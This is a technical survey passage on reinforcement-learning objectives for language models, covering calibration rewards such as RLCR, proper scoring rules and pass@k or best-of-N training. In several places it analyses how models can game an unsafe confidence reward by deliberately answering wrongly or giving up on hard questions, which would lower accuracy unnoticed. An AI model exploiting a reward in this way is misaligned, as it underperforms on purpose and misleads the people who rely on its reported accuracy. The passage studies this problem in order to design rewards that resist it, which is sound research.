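| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, plus classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR has by far the lowest calibration error on the training task, though its accuracy is about one point lower. On other tasks, the gap between confidence and accuracy is still about 21 points. The reward seems to matter more than the extra reasoning about uncertainty that RLCR requires. When the correctness-trained model had to analyze its uncertainty before stating its confidence, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. RLCR improved ECE less with a newer model, Qwen3-8B, from 0.36 with the correctness reward to 0.23.

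### Confidence rewards that a model can't game

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, work out which rewards of this kind are safe. Let $f(c)$ be the reward for a right answer with confidence $c$, and $g(c)$ the reward for a wrong one. The average reward, $p f(c)+(1-p)g(c)$, should be highest at $c=p$, so its slope there must be zero:

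$$p f'(p)+(1-p)g'(p)=0.$$

The model should also gain, or at least not lose, by becoming more accurate. An honest model earns $V(p)=p f(p)+(1-p)g(p)$. When we differentiate this, the terms with $f'$ and $g'$ cancel because of the equation above, leaving

$$V'(p)=f(p)-g(p).$$

More accuracy therefore pays whenever a right answer earns more than a wrong one at the same confidence. Since $f$ rises with confidence and $g$ falls, the difference is smallest at zero confidence, and that is the only place we need to check. Their theorem states that a reward is safe exactly when $f'(c)/(1-c)=-g'(c)/c$, this ratio is never negative, and $f\ge g$ as $c$ approaches 0. If the ratio is always positive, honesty is the only best choice. (The plain correctness reward is safe too, but it leaves the stated confidence entirely free.)

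A limited penalty is not enough by itself. If we double the squared-error term in RLCR, a right answer with 0% confidence earns −1 and a wrong one earns 0. A model that honestly reports its probability $p$ of being right then earns $p(2p-1)$ on average, which is negative when $p$ is between 0 and 50%.

We can also build the safe rewards out of quizzes. In a quiz that Adam Kalai and colleagues proposed, a right answer scores 1, declining to answer scores 0, and a wrong answer scores $-t/(1-t)$, where $t$ is the quiz's threshold. At $t=0.75$ a wrong answer scores $-3$, so answering has a positive expected score only for someone who is more than 75% sure. We can treat a stated confidence $c$ as answering every quiz whose threshold is below $c$, and add up the scores with some set of weights. Weights of $2(1-t)$ give exactly the RLCR reward. No quiz gives a positive score for a wrong answer,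 so the total for a deliberate mistake can't be positive either. Tan and colleagues prove that every safe reward is such a sum, plus a constant for right answers and an equal or smaller constant for wrong ones.

They then trained a 3-billion-parameter model on several of these rewards. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after training. HotpotQA-Modified has missing paragraphs, as in the RLCR experiment, and the other two datasets are math problems.

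| Reward | HotpotQA-Modified, easy | HotpotQA-Modified, hard | DeepMath, easy | BigMath, easy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness alone | 62.7 | 21.0 | 53.1 | 95.4 |
| RLCR | 63.2 | 20.3 | 51.1 | 95.3 |
| RLCR with the squared error doubled | 53.0 | 9.6 | 0.0 | 95.3 |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 20.2 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 93.9 |
| Squared error alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The pattern fits the theory. On the easy BigMath problems, the model's chance of success is well above both thresholds, so it gains nothing by giving up. On HotpotQA-Modified, the unsafe rewards reduced accuracy proportionally more on hard questions than on easy ones. Such selective failures could go unnoticed, because overall accuracy may still rise during training. A developer who prefers the logarithmic score can make it safe by multiplying it by about 0.19 and keeping stated confidence above 0.5%.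 In the experiments, the smaller multiplier alone prevented any visible exploit.

Models don't always exploit an unsafe reward. Damani and colleagues also trained their larger model with the logarithmic score on HotpotQA, and it kept an accuracy of 59.5%. They suspect that whether a model exploits the reward depends on the data and the model's size.

### Giving each answer as often as it is true

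Rewarding correctness can't train a policy to give each answer as often as it is likely to be true. In the opening example, X earns 0.7 on average and Y earns 0.3, so training pushes the policy from 70–30 toward 100–0. No other fixed reward helps, because the target is a mixture of answers, as it is when matching a population's opinions. Here, though, the mixture depends on the chance that each answer is true, not on how many people believe it.

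A policy-dependent reward can produce calibration. It gives each sampled answer $a$ the score $z_a-\pi(a)$, where $z_a$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and $\pi(a)$ is the policy's probability of giving it. Suppose X is right 70% of the time and Y is right 30% of the time. When the policy answers X and Y equally often, X earns $0.7-0.5=0.2$ on average and Y earns $0.3-0.5=-0.2$, so X becomes more common. At 90–10 the signs reverse, and X becomes less common. At 70–30 both answers earn zero on average, so training no longer shifts the policy on average.

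Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026), in *Narrow Decision Models*, explain why in one line. Policy-gradient training multiplies each answer's reward by the gradient of its log-probability, so the average update is

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[(z_a-\pi(a))\nabla\log\pi(a)\big]=\sum_a(z_a-\pi(a))\nabla\pi(a)=-\tfrac12\nabla\sum_a(\pi(a)-z_a)^2.$$

The last sum is the Brier score, the squared error of the whole distribution measured against the truth. It is a proper scoring rule, so its average over many similar questions is lowest when the policy's probabilities match the true chances.

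Antunes and colleagues, who build small models for routing legal documents, credit this reward to an open-source project and don't use it themselves. When the right answer is known, a program can compute the Brier score over all the options and follow its gradient directly, without the noise of sampling. The reward is useful when only the result of the chosen action is known. For example, an office that sends a document to the wrong department learns that the choice was wrong, but not which department was right.

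The derivation treats $\pi(a)$ in the reward as a constant during each update. A program that maximized the average reward itself would stop at 60–40, where the average is 0.02, instead of at 70–30, where it is zero. Standard GRPO would also make the method fail when there are only two possible answers. On any one question, the right answer gets a higher reward than the wrong one, but GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which removes the size of the difference. The update is then the same as for the plain correctness reward, which leads back to 100–0. Damani and colleagues and Tan and colleagues leave out this division when they train with their own rewards.

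Matching frequencies lowers accuracy. If X is right with probability 70% and Y with probability 30%, a policy that gives each answer in those proportions is right $0.7^2+0.3^2=58\%$ of the time, while always answering X is right 70% of the time. Someone who asks once is better served by X with a stated confidence of 70%. The frequencies are more useful to a program that draws many answers and uses their shares as a measure of confidence.

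### Why pretrained models can be calibrated over meanings

Many models give answers at roughly the right frequencies before any reinforcement learning. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sample many answers to a question from a model and group them by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one. They take the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. In tests on four datasets with models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, this confidence was reliably well calibrated for pretrained models that answered in a word or a sentence.

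Pretraining minimizes the average of $-\log\pi$ over real text, a proper scoring rule for the next piece of text. Less obviously, this should also calibrate the meanings of whole answers. Suppose that on some questions the largest group of answers with the same meaning has a 70% share but is right only 60% of the time. The model could reduce its loss by making every wording of that answer slightly less likely on those questions. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated over meanings exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce its loss.

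The rest of the argument is less certain. They assume that pretraining finds every improvement that is easy for the model to learn. They argue that an adjustment is easy to learn if the model can predict, before it writes the first word, how often it will give each meaning, because the first word already favors some answers over others. The model doesn't have to know which answer is right. For both steps, they have proved only weaker statements.

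If this account is correct, long reasoning should disrupt calibration, because a model often can't predict its conclusion before it has worked through the problem. Reinforcement learning should disrupt it too, because a reward for correctness is not a proper scoring rule for the answer distribution and doesn't push a policy at 100–0 back toward 70–30. Consistent with this, experiments found that pretrained models that reasoned first, and models that had gone through later training, were not reliably calibrated. The theory implies that the usual reason to expect calibration no longer applies to these models, but it doesn't prove that they must be miscalibrated.

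### Why calibration error is a poor target

Suppose two models both assign 70% confidence to every answer, but one is right 90% of the time and the other 50%. Each has an ECE of 0.2. If we toss a fair coin before each question to decide which model answers, the combined system still assigns 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time, so its ECE is zero. Because the mixture has a lower ECE than either model, the goal fails the mixing test, and no fixed reward for single answers can rank policies by calibration error.

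The negative of ECE is a concave goal, so a recomputed reward exists for it, but that reward can favor wrong answers. In a confidence band where the model states 70% and is right 90% of the time, a right answer earns −0.3 and a wrong one earns +0.7. Training might close the gap by raising the stated confidence, but it could also close it by making the model answer more questions wrongly.

A low calibration error doesn't require knowing anything about individual questions either. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that a model can push its ECE toward zero by always stating its overall accuracy. Take a model that is right on 90% of easy questions and 30% of hard ones, with equal numbers of each. The table compares two ways of stating its confidence. The ranking score is the chance that a random right answer has higher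 confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counted as half. (Researchers call it AUROC.)

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score (lower is better) | Ranking score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% on every question | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 90% on easy questions, 30% on hard ones | 0 | 0.15 | 0.81 |

Only the second model can show a user which answers to check, but ECE doesn't distinguish it from the first. Damani and colleagues saw a similar effect. Their correctness-trained model stated 85% to 100% confidence on nearly everything, and it looked well calibrated on one set of common-sense questions because it happened to be right about 90% of the time.

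The Brier score isn't enough either, because the model that always gave an invalid answer with 0% confidence got a perfect score. Evaluators therefore need to report accuracy as well. Developers rarely report calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results.

### Overconfidence after training on checkable answers

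*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tracked Qwen3-8B through GRPO training on math problems. The model's average confidence on the AIME 2024 competition rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Calibration error, measured only in the bands where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

Results are more mixed for ordinary ECE. *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) trained models on math problems and tested them on math and other subjects. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) used multiple-choice questions and content moderation, and measured the model's confidence as the probability of the final answer token. The table shows results before and after training with a reward for correctness alone.

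| Study, model and test | Accuracy | ECE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Damani and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 39.7% → 63.0% | 0.53 → 0.37 |
| Damani and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B, other tasks | 53.3% → 53.9% | 0.40 → 0.46 |
| Lee and Lee, Qwen3-8B, math | 55.6% → 66.6% | 0.42 → 0.32 |
| Lee and Lee, Qwen3-8B, other tasks | 51.4% → 47.2% | 0.34 → 0.48 |
| Lee and Lee, Llama-8B, math | 33.2% → 59.5% | 0.63 → 0.35 |
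| Lee and Lee, Llama-8B, other tasks | 46.0% → 40.5% | 0.44 → 0.53 |
| Yaldiz and colleagues, Qwen3-8B, CommonsenseQA | 80.5% → 83.8% | 0.17 → 0.15 |

A model that states 100% confidence on every question has an ECE of one minus its accuracy. The correctness-trained model of Damani and colleagues almost exactly fits this pattern, with 63.0% accuracy and an ECE of 0.37 on HotpotQA, and 53.9% accuracy and an ECE of 0.46 on other tasks. Its calibration error fell on the training task because accuracy rose toward a confidence that was already too high. So this training usually does not worsen calibration on the tasks a model trained on, contrary to the common claim. On unfamiliar tasks, the studies disagree. ECE rose in the results above from Damani and colleagues and from Lee and Lee, but Yaldiz and colleagues found that it fell on both of their unfamiliar question sets. For Qwen3-8B, it fell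 from 0.07 to 0.05 on one and from 0.15 to 0.14 on the other.

Yaldiz and colleagues also compared GRPO with supervised training on the right answers, using three sizes of Qwen3 and four sets of questions. Supervised training gave lower ECE in all twelve comparisons, while GRPO gave higher accuracy in eleven. For Qwen3-8B on CommonsenseQA, supervised training gave an ECE of 0.06. The lower ECE fits the theory, since the supervised loss is a proper scoring rule. But the comparison isn't clean, because the supervised models answered immediately while the GRPO models reasoned first. After a model has reasoned to an answer, the final token mostly copies the conclusion, so its probability is close to 1 even when the reasoning is weak. The fix that Yaldiz and colleagues propose adjusts that token's probability directly and lowers ECE by up to 9 points.

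### Separating reasoning from confidence

Ma and colleagues attribute the problem to using one reward for both correctness and calibration. In their method, decoupled calibration policy optimization (DCPO), the model reasons, answers and then states its confidence. The correctness reward updates only the reasoning and the answer, and the calibration reward updates only the stated confidence. The target for the confidence combines the answer's own correctness with the share of correct answers in its GRPO group, which is a less noisy estimate of the model's chance of being correct.

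On five math benchmarks, DCPO reduced the ECE of Qwen3-8B from 0.435 to 0.128. Its accuracy matched GRPO's and was 4.3% higher than RLCR's. One weakness is that DCPO penalizes the absolute difference between the stated confidence and its target, which, as Tan and colleagues note, is not a proper scoring rule. If a single answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating 100% gives an average absolute error of 0.30, lower than the 0.42 from honestly stating 70%. Using the group's share of right answers in the target reduces this problem, because that share is usually near 70%.

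They also offer a proof that accuracy and calibration conflict when a model is overconfident. Right answers tend to come with higher confidence than wrong ones, so making right answers more common also raises average confidence, which is already too high. But the proof holds accuracy fixed when calculating the effect on calibration. Suppose right answers come with 95% confidence and wrong ones with 85%, and the model is right half the time. Its average confidence is 90%, which is 40 points above its accuracy. If accuracy rises to 60%, average confidence rises only to 91%, and the gap shrinks to 31 points. The proof therefore doesn't establish that a more accurate model must be worse calibrated.

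Lee and Lee keep a single reward but ask the model for its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. To the RLCR reward they add a penalty for right answers when the two confidences differ, and for wrong answers when confidence in the reasoning is high. Their method, RL-ARC, had a lower ECE than RLCR for all three models, both on math and on other tasks. For Llama-8B on other tasks, ECE was 0.19 with RL-ARC and 0.28 with RLCR. Some of this improvement may come from a bias toward caution, since the extra penalty makes it optimal to understate confidence rather than report it honestly, which helps an overconfident model. If both penalties have a weight of 0.5, a model that is right 70% of the time does best by stating 63%.

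Calibration-aware policy optimization (CAPO) has the narrower aim of making a model assign a higher average log-probability per token to its right answers than to its wrong answers to the same question. In *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) observed that this ranking gets worse during GRPO training even as accuracy improves. GRPO in effect sums the margins between right and wrong answers, so a very large margin in an easy pair can offset several pairs ranked in the wrong order.

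CAPO gives more weight to pairs in which the wrong answer ranks above the right one. If $t$ is the right answer's lead, the weight is proportional to $1/(1+e^{t/\tau})$, where $\tau$ sets how sharply the weight falls as the lead grows. With $\tau=1$, this expression is 0.12 when the right answer leads by 2 and 0.88 when it trails by 2. The program also ignores right answers to which the reference model assigns very low probability, since they may be lucky guesses. It ignores wrong answers with very high probability under that model as well, since they may contain only a small slip.

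CAPO improved the ranking score by up to 15% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with accuracy similar to or better than GRPO's. But it doesn't make a model's confidence match its accuracy. A model that is 99% confident in every right answer and 98% confident in every wrong one ranks them perfectly and is still badly overconfident about its mistakes.

### Does honest confidence cost accuracy?

Researchers disagree about whether RLCR makes models less accurate. The table compares RLCR with the correctness reward on the kind of task the models were trained on.

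| Study, model and test | Correctness reward | RLCR | RL-ARC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Damani and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | not tested |
| Damani and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B, math | 72.9% | 72.7% | not tested |
| Lee and Lee, Qwen2.5-7B, math | 56.9% | 54.8% | 56.5% |
| Lee and Lee, Qwen3-8B, math | 66.6% | 66.0% | 66.1% |
| Lee and Lee, Llama-8B, math | 59.5% | 52.1% | 56.7% |

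The losses range from negligible to serious. They must come from training that doesn't reach the best policy, not from the goal itself, since the best policy under RLCR always gives the answer most likely to be right.

The formula $p^2$ suggests one cause. Under RLCR, raising the chance of success from 10% to 11% adds 0.0021 to an honest model's reward, while raising it from 90% to 91% adds 0.018. The correctness reward rises by 0.01 in both cases. RLCR therefore gives the model much less reason than the correctness reward does to improve on questions it rarely gets right. This would explain why Damani and colleagues saw almost no loss on their math tests, while Ma and colleagues saw a noticeable one on AIME, and Lee and Lee, who included AIME in their math average, also found losses.

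One result from Tan and colleagues supports this explanation. They tested another safe reward, which gives $c$ for a right answer and $c+\log(1-c)$ for a wrong one. When the model has a 10% chance of success, this reward gives it about half as much incentive to improve as RLCR does. On DeepMath problems of medium difficulty, the model trained with it was right 23% of the time, compared with 38% for RLCR and 39% for correctness alone. On the easier BigMath set, its accuracy was less than one point lower.

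Training the confidence separately avoids this problem but may calibrate less well. Damani and colleagues took a model already trained for correctness and rewarded only its stated confidence and its analysis of its uncertainty. Accuracy on HotpotQA stayed at 62.0%, but the ECE was 0.08, compared with 0.03 for RLCR. A developer could also keep the single reward but give a larger bonus for right answers. Honest confidence is still optimal if the bonus rises from 1 to 3. The incentive to improve is then less than twice as large at a 90% chance of success as at 10%, rather than nine times as large.

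## The best of several attempts

The RLCR reward increases only slightly when a model gets better at questions it rarely answers correctly. A goal that counts only the best of several attempts increases much more, because a small chance of success on each attempt adds up. This kind of goal suits tasks where a program can check many answers and keep one that works, such as writing code that must pass tests.

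Best-of-$N$ sampling draws $N$ independent answers to a prompt, scores them and keeps the one with the highest score. The goal is the expected score of the answer it keeps. When answers are simply right or wrong, researchers usually write $k$ for the number of attempts and call the goal pass@k, the probability that at least one attempt is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$,

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k.$$

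A model that is right 10% of the time has a pass@8 of 57%.

### Why the expected maximum is concave

Takakura and colleagues prove that best-of-$N$ goals are concave in the policy, and a short argument shows why. Let $G_\pi(t)$ be the probability that one answer from policy $\pi$ scores at most $t$. This is a sum of answer probabilities, so it is linear in $\pi$. The best of $N$ independent answers scores at most $t$ only if all of them do, which has probability $G_\pi(t)^N$. For scores between 0 and 1, the expected maximum is therefore

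$$\int_0^1\big(1-G_\pi(t)^N\big)\,dt.$$

The function $z^N$ is convex for $z$ between 0 and 1, so $1-G_\pi(t)^N$ is concave in $\pi$ for every $t$, and so is the integral.

Concavity allows the best policy to be a mixture but doesn't require it. If a prompt has one correct answer and the model can learn it, always giving that answer makes $p=1$, which maximizes pass@k for every $k$. Varying the answers doesn't help here, although people often describe pass@k training as a way to get varied answers. For a single prompt, pass@k goes up exactly when $p$ does, so it ranks policies just as expected reward does and passes the mixing test.

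With graded scores, the two goals can give different rankings of policies even for one prompt. Suppose answers A, B and C score 1, 0.5 and 0. Always answering B has the same expected reward as an even mixture of A and C, but the best of two attempts averages 0.75 with the mixture and 0.5 with B. Always answering A is best under both goals, so maximizing a fixed reward still gives the best policy.

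Pass@1 and pass@k have different best policies only if something stops the model from always giving the best answer. The model may be unable to tell which answer is right, its users may want different things, or improving on one prompt may make it worse on another.

### Prompts that look alike

Suppose some prompts look the same to a model because they leave out a detail that decides the answer. A is right on 60% of them and B on 40%. If the model answers A with probability $q$, then

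$$\text{pass@}1=0.6q+0.4(1-q),\qquad \text{pass@}2=1-0.6(1-q)^2-0.4q^2.$$

The second formula subtracts the probabilities of the two ways to fail, which are answering B twice when A is right and answering A twice when B is right.

Pass@1 is highest when the model always answers A, which succeeds 60% of the time. A second attempt then adds nothing, so pass@2 is also 60%. The best policy for pass@2 answers A only 60% of the time, which raises pass@2 to 76% but lowers pass@1 to 52%.

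For $k$ attempts, the best odds of answering A rather than B are $(0.6/0.4)^{1/(k-1)}$. With two attempts, the best policy gives each answer as often as it is right, as a calibrated answer distribution does. With eight, the best split is nearly even, at 51% to 49%. A fixed score for the whole batch makes such a mixture the only best policy, but no fixed reward for single answers does.

If the second attempt could depend on the first answer, the model would not need to randomize, because it could try A and then B and always succeed.

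### Users who want different things

Takakura and colleagues study a case in which answers lie on a scale from 0 to 1 and there are two kinds of users. One kind rewards an answer $y$ with $1-y^2$, and the other with $1-(1-y)^2$, so the first wants 0 and the second wants 1. Maximizing the average of the two rewards produces a model that always answers 0.5, which gives every user a reward of 0.75.

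Now suppose each user draws $N$ answers and keeps a favorite. Their Proposition 3.1 gives the policy that is best on average for the two kinds of user. Its density is

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\alpha\,y^{\alpha-1}(1-y)^{\alpha-1}}{\big(y^\alpha+(1-y)^\alpha\big)^2},\qquad \alpha=\frac1{N-1}.$$

This is easier to read as the share $F(t)$ of answers that lie below a point $t$:

$$\frac{F(t)}{1-F(t)}=\Big(\frac{t}{1-t}\Big)^{1/(N-1)}.$$

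The formula is the same as for look-alike prompts, with $t$ in place of 0.6. With $N=2$, the answers spread evenly over the scale, and both kinds of user get 0.83 on average. With $N=8$, 42% of the answers lie within 0.1 of each end.

In the first experiment with a language model, one reward favored answers with a length of 50 and the other a length of 150. Ordinary GRPO on the average reward produced medium-length answers that suited neither preference. Non-linear GRPO, which recomputes the reward as the policy changes, produced a mix of short and long answers, and the mix became more polarized as $N$ grew.

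The second experiment used reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, with $N=4$, and larger reward models scored the results. With best-of-4 sampling, the new models achieved better combinations of helpfulness and harmlessness than models trained on a weighted sum of the two scores. Without it, they did no better. This training is therefore useful only if users, or a program acting for them, will choose among several answers.

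The goal also seems better suited to matters of taste, such as length, than to safety. It measures helpfulness on the most helpful of four answers and harmlessness on the most harmless, which may be a different answer. A policy that mixes reckless answers with refusals could score well on both, but a user who picked the most helpful answer would often get a reckless one.

### How pass@k changes training

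To train for pass@k, we need to know how it changes with the model's weights $\theta$. The chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta\,\text{pass@}k=k(1-p)^{k-1}\,\nabla_\theta\,p,$$

which is the pass@1 gradient times a weight. For $k=8$, the weight is about 7.5 when the model succeeds 1% of the time and less than one millionth when it succeeds 90% of the time. It falls below 1 at a success rate of about 26%. Training for pass@8 therefore shifts effort from prompts the model usually gets right to prompts it rarely gets right.

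On any single prompt, the two gradients point in the same direction. Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) report in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* that Yang Yu has used this fact to argue that pass@k is a useful measure of exploration but a doubtful training objective. The weight also can't help when no answer in a sampled group is correct, because there is then no correct answer to reinforce.

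Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, show how to estimate pass@k and its gradient without bias from any group of $n\ge k$ answers. If $c$ of them are right, the estimate of pass@k is

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k},$$

the share of all possible sets of $k$ answers that contain a right one. With 2 right answers out of 16 and $k=4$, this is 0.45. Putting the observed success rate of 2/16 into the formula for pass@k would give 0.41. That estimate is too low on average, because the formula is concave in $p$.

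To compute the gradient, the program has to give each answer a share of the credit. In the version Walder and Karkhanis used for their experiments, the program takes every set of $k$ answers that contains a given answer and calculates how much the best score in the set would drop without that answer. It adds up these drops and divides by the total number of sets of size $k$. A right answer thus earns credit only in sets where all the others are wrong. In the example, each right answer earns 0.2. If 12 of the 16 answers were right, each right answer would earn only 0.002.

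The same rule works for graded scores. Suppose four programs pass 20%, 40%, 60% and 90% of their tests, and $k=2$. They earn 0, 0.03, 0.10 and 0.25. The code that computes these values doesn't have to go through every set, because it can sort the scores and count how often each program would be the best.

When answers are graded only as right or wrong, GRPO's division by the standard deviation would undo this weighting. With 2 right answers out of 16, each right answer gets an advantage of +2.65 and each wrong one gets −0.38, whatever $k$ is. A developer who wants to train for pass@k has to remove or change the division.

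Walder and Karkhanis trained three models with 16 answers per prompt. The table compares training the two larger models for pass@1 with training them for pass@8. All figures are percentages on problems the models hadn't trained on.

| Model and test | pass@1, trained for pass@1 | pass@1, trained for pass@8 | pass@8, trained for pass@1 | pass@8, trained for pass@8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
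| Gemma 2 9B, math | 22.2 | 20.7 | 37.1 | 42.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, math | 51.2 | 48.6 | 55.4 | 59.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B, code | 37.7 | 35.8 | 55.1 | 65.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, code | 67.4 | 63.6 | 71.1 | 76.8 |

In every row, training for pass@8 improves pass@8 and lowers pass@1. Starting with $k=8$ and switching to $k=1$ after 1,500 steps avoided the loss in pass@1 and kept some of the gain at higher $k$.

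On harder problems there was no trade-off, because training for pass@8 also produced the higher pass@1. Walder and Karkhanis tested the models on the easy part of ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that was still very hard for them. Gemma's pass@1 was 2% after training for pass@1 and 27% after training for pass@8. For Llama, the figures were 3% and 30%. Training for pass@1 stalled because the models rarely found a solution to learn from. Over the whole run, Gemma solved 12% of its training puzzles at least once with pass@1 training and 84% with pass@8 training.

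### Less noisy credit

The credits in this method are never negative, so training makes some sampled answers more likely but never directly makes a bad one less likely. The updates are right on average but noisier than they need to be. The usual remedy for this noise is to subtract the average credit of the other answers in the group, but that would bias the updates here, because each answer affects the credits of the others.

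Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026), in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, solve this by recalculating the other answers' credits as if the given answer were absent. An answer's credit then becomes the average best score of sets that contain it, minus the average best score of sets of the same size that don't. With 2 right answers out of 16 and $k=4$, each right answer gets +0.73 and each wrong one −0.10, so the credits in the group add up to zero. On the same scale, the earlier method gives right answers 0.80 and wrong ones 0.

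Takashiro and colleagues trained two models with $k=2$ and tested them on five sets of math problems. With 256 attempts per problem, success was 5.2% higher than with Walder and Karkhanis's method for the 7-billion-parameter model and 2.4% higher for the 3-billion-parameter one. Plain GRPO was competitive with very few attempts. They also report a 77% drop in gradient variance by the end of training, but they estimated the variance from the optimizer's running averages instead of measuring it directly.

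Several other methods are closely related. Takashiro and colleagues show that two of them use the same credits apart from a scaling factor.

### When prompts compete

Training for pass@k can lower pass@1, even though the two gradients point in the same direction on every single prompt. Barakat and colleagues attribute this to prompt interference: all prompts share the same weights, so an update that helps with one prompt can hurt on another. A model that could learn the right answer to every prompt would maximize both pass@1 and pass@k.

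Let $J_k$ be the average pass@k over all prompts. For each prompt $x$ with success probability $p(x)$, they define an agreement score

$$a(x)=\nabla p(x)\cdot\nabla J_1.$$

It is positive if a small update that helps with this prompt also raises average pass@1, and negative if the update lowers it. Weighting the prompts as pass@k does gives

$$\nabla J_k\cdot\nabla J_1=\mathbb{E}_x\big[k(1-p(x))^{k-1}a(x)\big].$$

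If this number is negative, a small enough step toward higher pass@k lowers pass@1. With equal weights, the average of $a(x)$ is the squared length of $\nabla J_1$, which can't be negative. A conflict therefore requires that some prompts have negative agreement and that pass@k gives them enough extra weight to outweigh the rest. This happens when the prompts the model rarely solves also interfere with the others. If all the interfering prompts are harder than the rest by a clear margin, a large enough $k$ always produces a conflict.

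The look-alike prompts are an extreme case, since anything that helps when A is right hurts when B is right. If the model answers A 90% of the time, raising pass@1 requires more A's, while raising pass@2 requires fewer. Barakat and colleagues give a similar example with two nearly identical prompts that need opposite answers. The model solves one 86% of the time and the other 10% of the time. For $k=10$, their weights are 0.0000002 and 3.9, so the easy prompt has almost no effect on training. One large step raises average pass@10 from 0.83 to 0.95 but lowers average pass@1 from 0.48 to 0.46.

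They looked for the same pattern in two reasoning models on competition math. For the first model, on a selected set of 86 hard and 464 easy prompts, the average agreement was positive with equal weights and negative with the pass@k weights. For the second model, 29 hard prompts outweighed 627 easy ones. These sets leave out prompts of medium difficulty, and the gradients cover only the models' final hidden layer, so the test shows that conflicts can occur in real models but not how common they are.

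Barakat and colleagues obtained more direct evidence by training a 1.5-billion-parameter math model for pass@8, with five repetitions. After 500 steps, pass@8 had risen from 83.8% to 85.5% and pass@1 had fallen from 70.1% to 67.7%. The pass@8 and pass@1 gradients were nearly perpendicular at the start and became increasingly opposed as training went on. The researchers updated only 2.6 million added parameters, which may have made the competition between prompts stronger than it would be if they had trained the whole model.

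The conflict is not inevitable. In Walder and Karkhanis's puzzle experiments, extra weight on hard prompts also raised pass@1, presumably because what the models learned from one puzzle helped with others. Barakat and colleagues suggest checking for interference before choosing a large $k$, and limiting the weight of interfering prompts, but they haven't tested these remedies in training.

### Curving the success rate across prompts

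Pass@k is one of many goals that apply a curve $g$ to each prompt's success rate and then take the average, $\mathbb{E}_x[g(p(x))]$. Training for such a goal weights each prompt by the slope of the curve, $g'(p)$. *CurveRL* (Sun, Zhao et al., 2026) explains that GRPO also belongs to this family when answers are graded only as right or wrong. In large groups, its division by the standard deviation gives each prompt the weight $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which corresponds to the curve $2\arcsin\sqrt p$. Standard GRPO therefore does not quite maximize the average success rate.

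*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes the curve $\log p$, whose slope is $1/p$, and calls the method MaxRL. The logarithm combines pass@k for every $k$:

$$\nabla\log p=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac1k\,\nabla\,\text{pass@}k.$$

Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term, but a program that draws $N$ answers can estimate the first $N$ terms. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up the gradients of the right answers' log-probabilities and divides by $N$, while MaxRL divides by the number of right answers. *RL2ML* (2026) notes that MaxRL's method gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the sum up to $k=N$. The resulting weight is $(1-(1-p)^N)/p$, which never exceeds $N$.

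| Success rate | pass@1 | pass@8 | GRPO | $\log p$ | MaxRL with 8 answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1 | 7.5 | 10 | 100 | 7.7 |
| 10% | 1 | 3.8 | 3.3 | 10 | 5.7 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.06 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 90% | 1 | 0.0000008 | 3.3 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

With eight answers, MaxRL treats very hard prompts much as pass@8 does, but it still gives weight to easy ones. It also favors varied answers when the model can't tell prompts apart. Suppose one answer is right for 60% of such prompts and another is right for the rest, and the model gives the first with probability $q$. The average of $\log p$ is then $0.6\log q+0.4\log(1-q)$, a proper scoring rule that is highest at $q=0.6$. MaxRL would therefore lead the model to split its answers 60–40, as pass@2 does, even though this lowers pass@1.

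On a single prompt that the model can learn, MaxRL does not favor variety among right answers. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, show that

$$\log p=-\mathrm{KL}(\pi^+\,\|\,\pi),$$

where $\pi^+$ is the policy's own distribution with the wrong answers removed. An ideal update toward $\pi^+$ keeps the odds between right answers as they are. They also argue that real updates gradually reduce variety because of sampling noise. Random changes that cancel out on average still tend to lower entropy, since entropy is concave.

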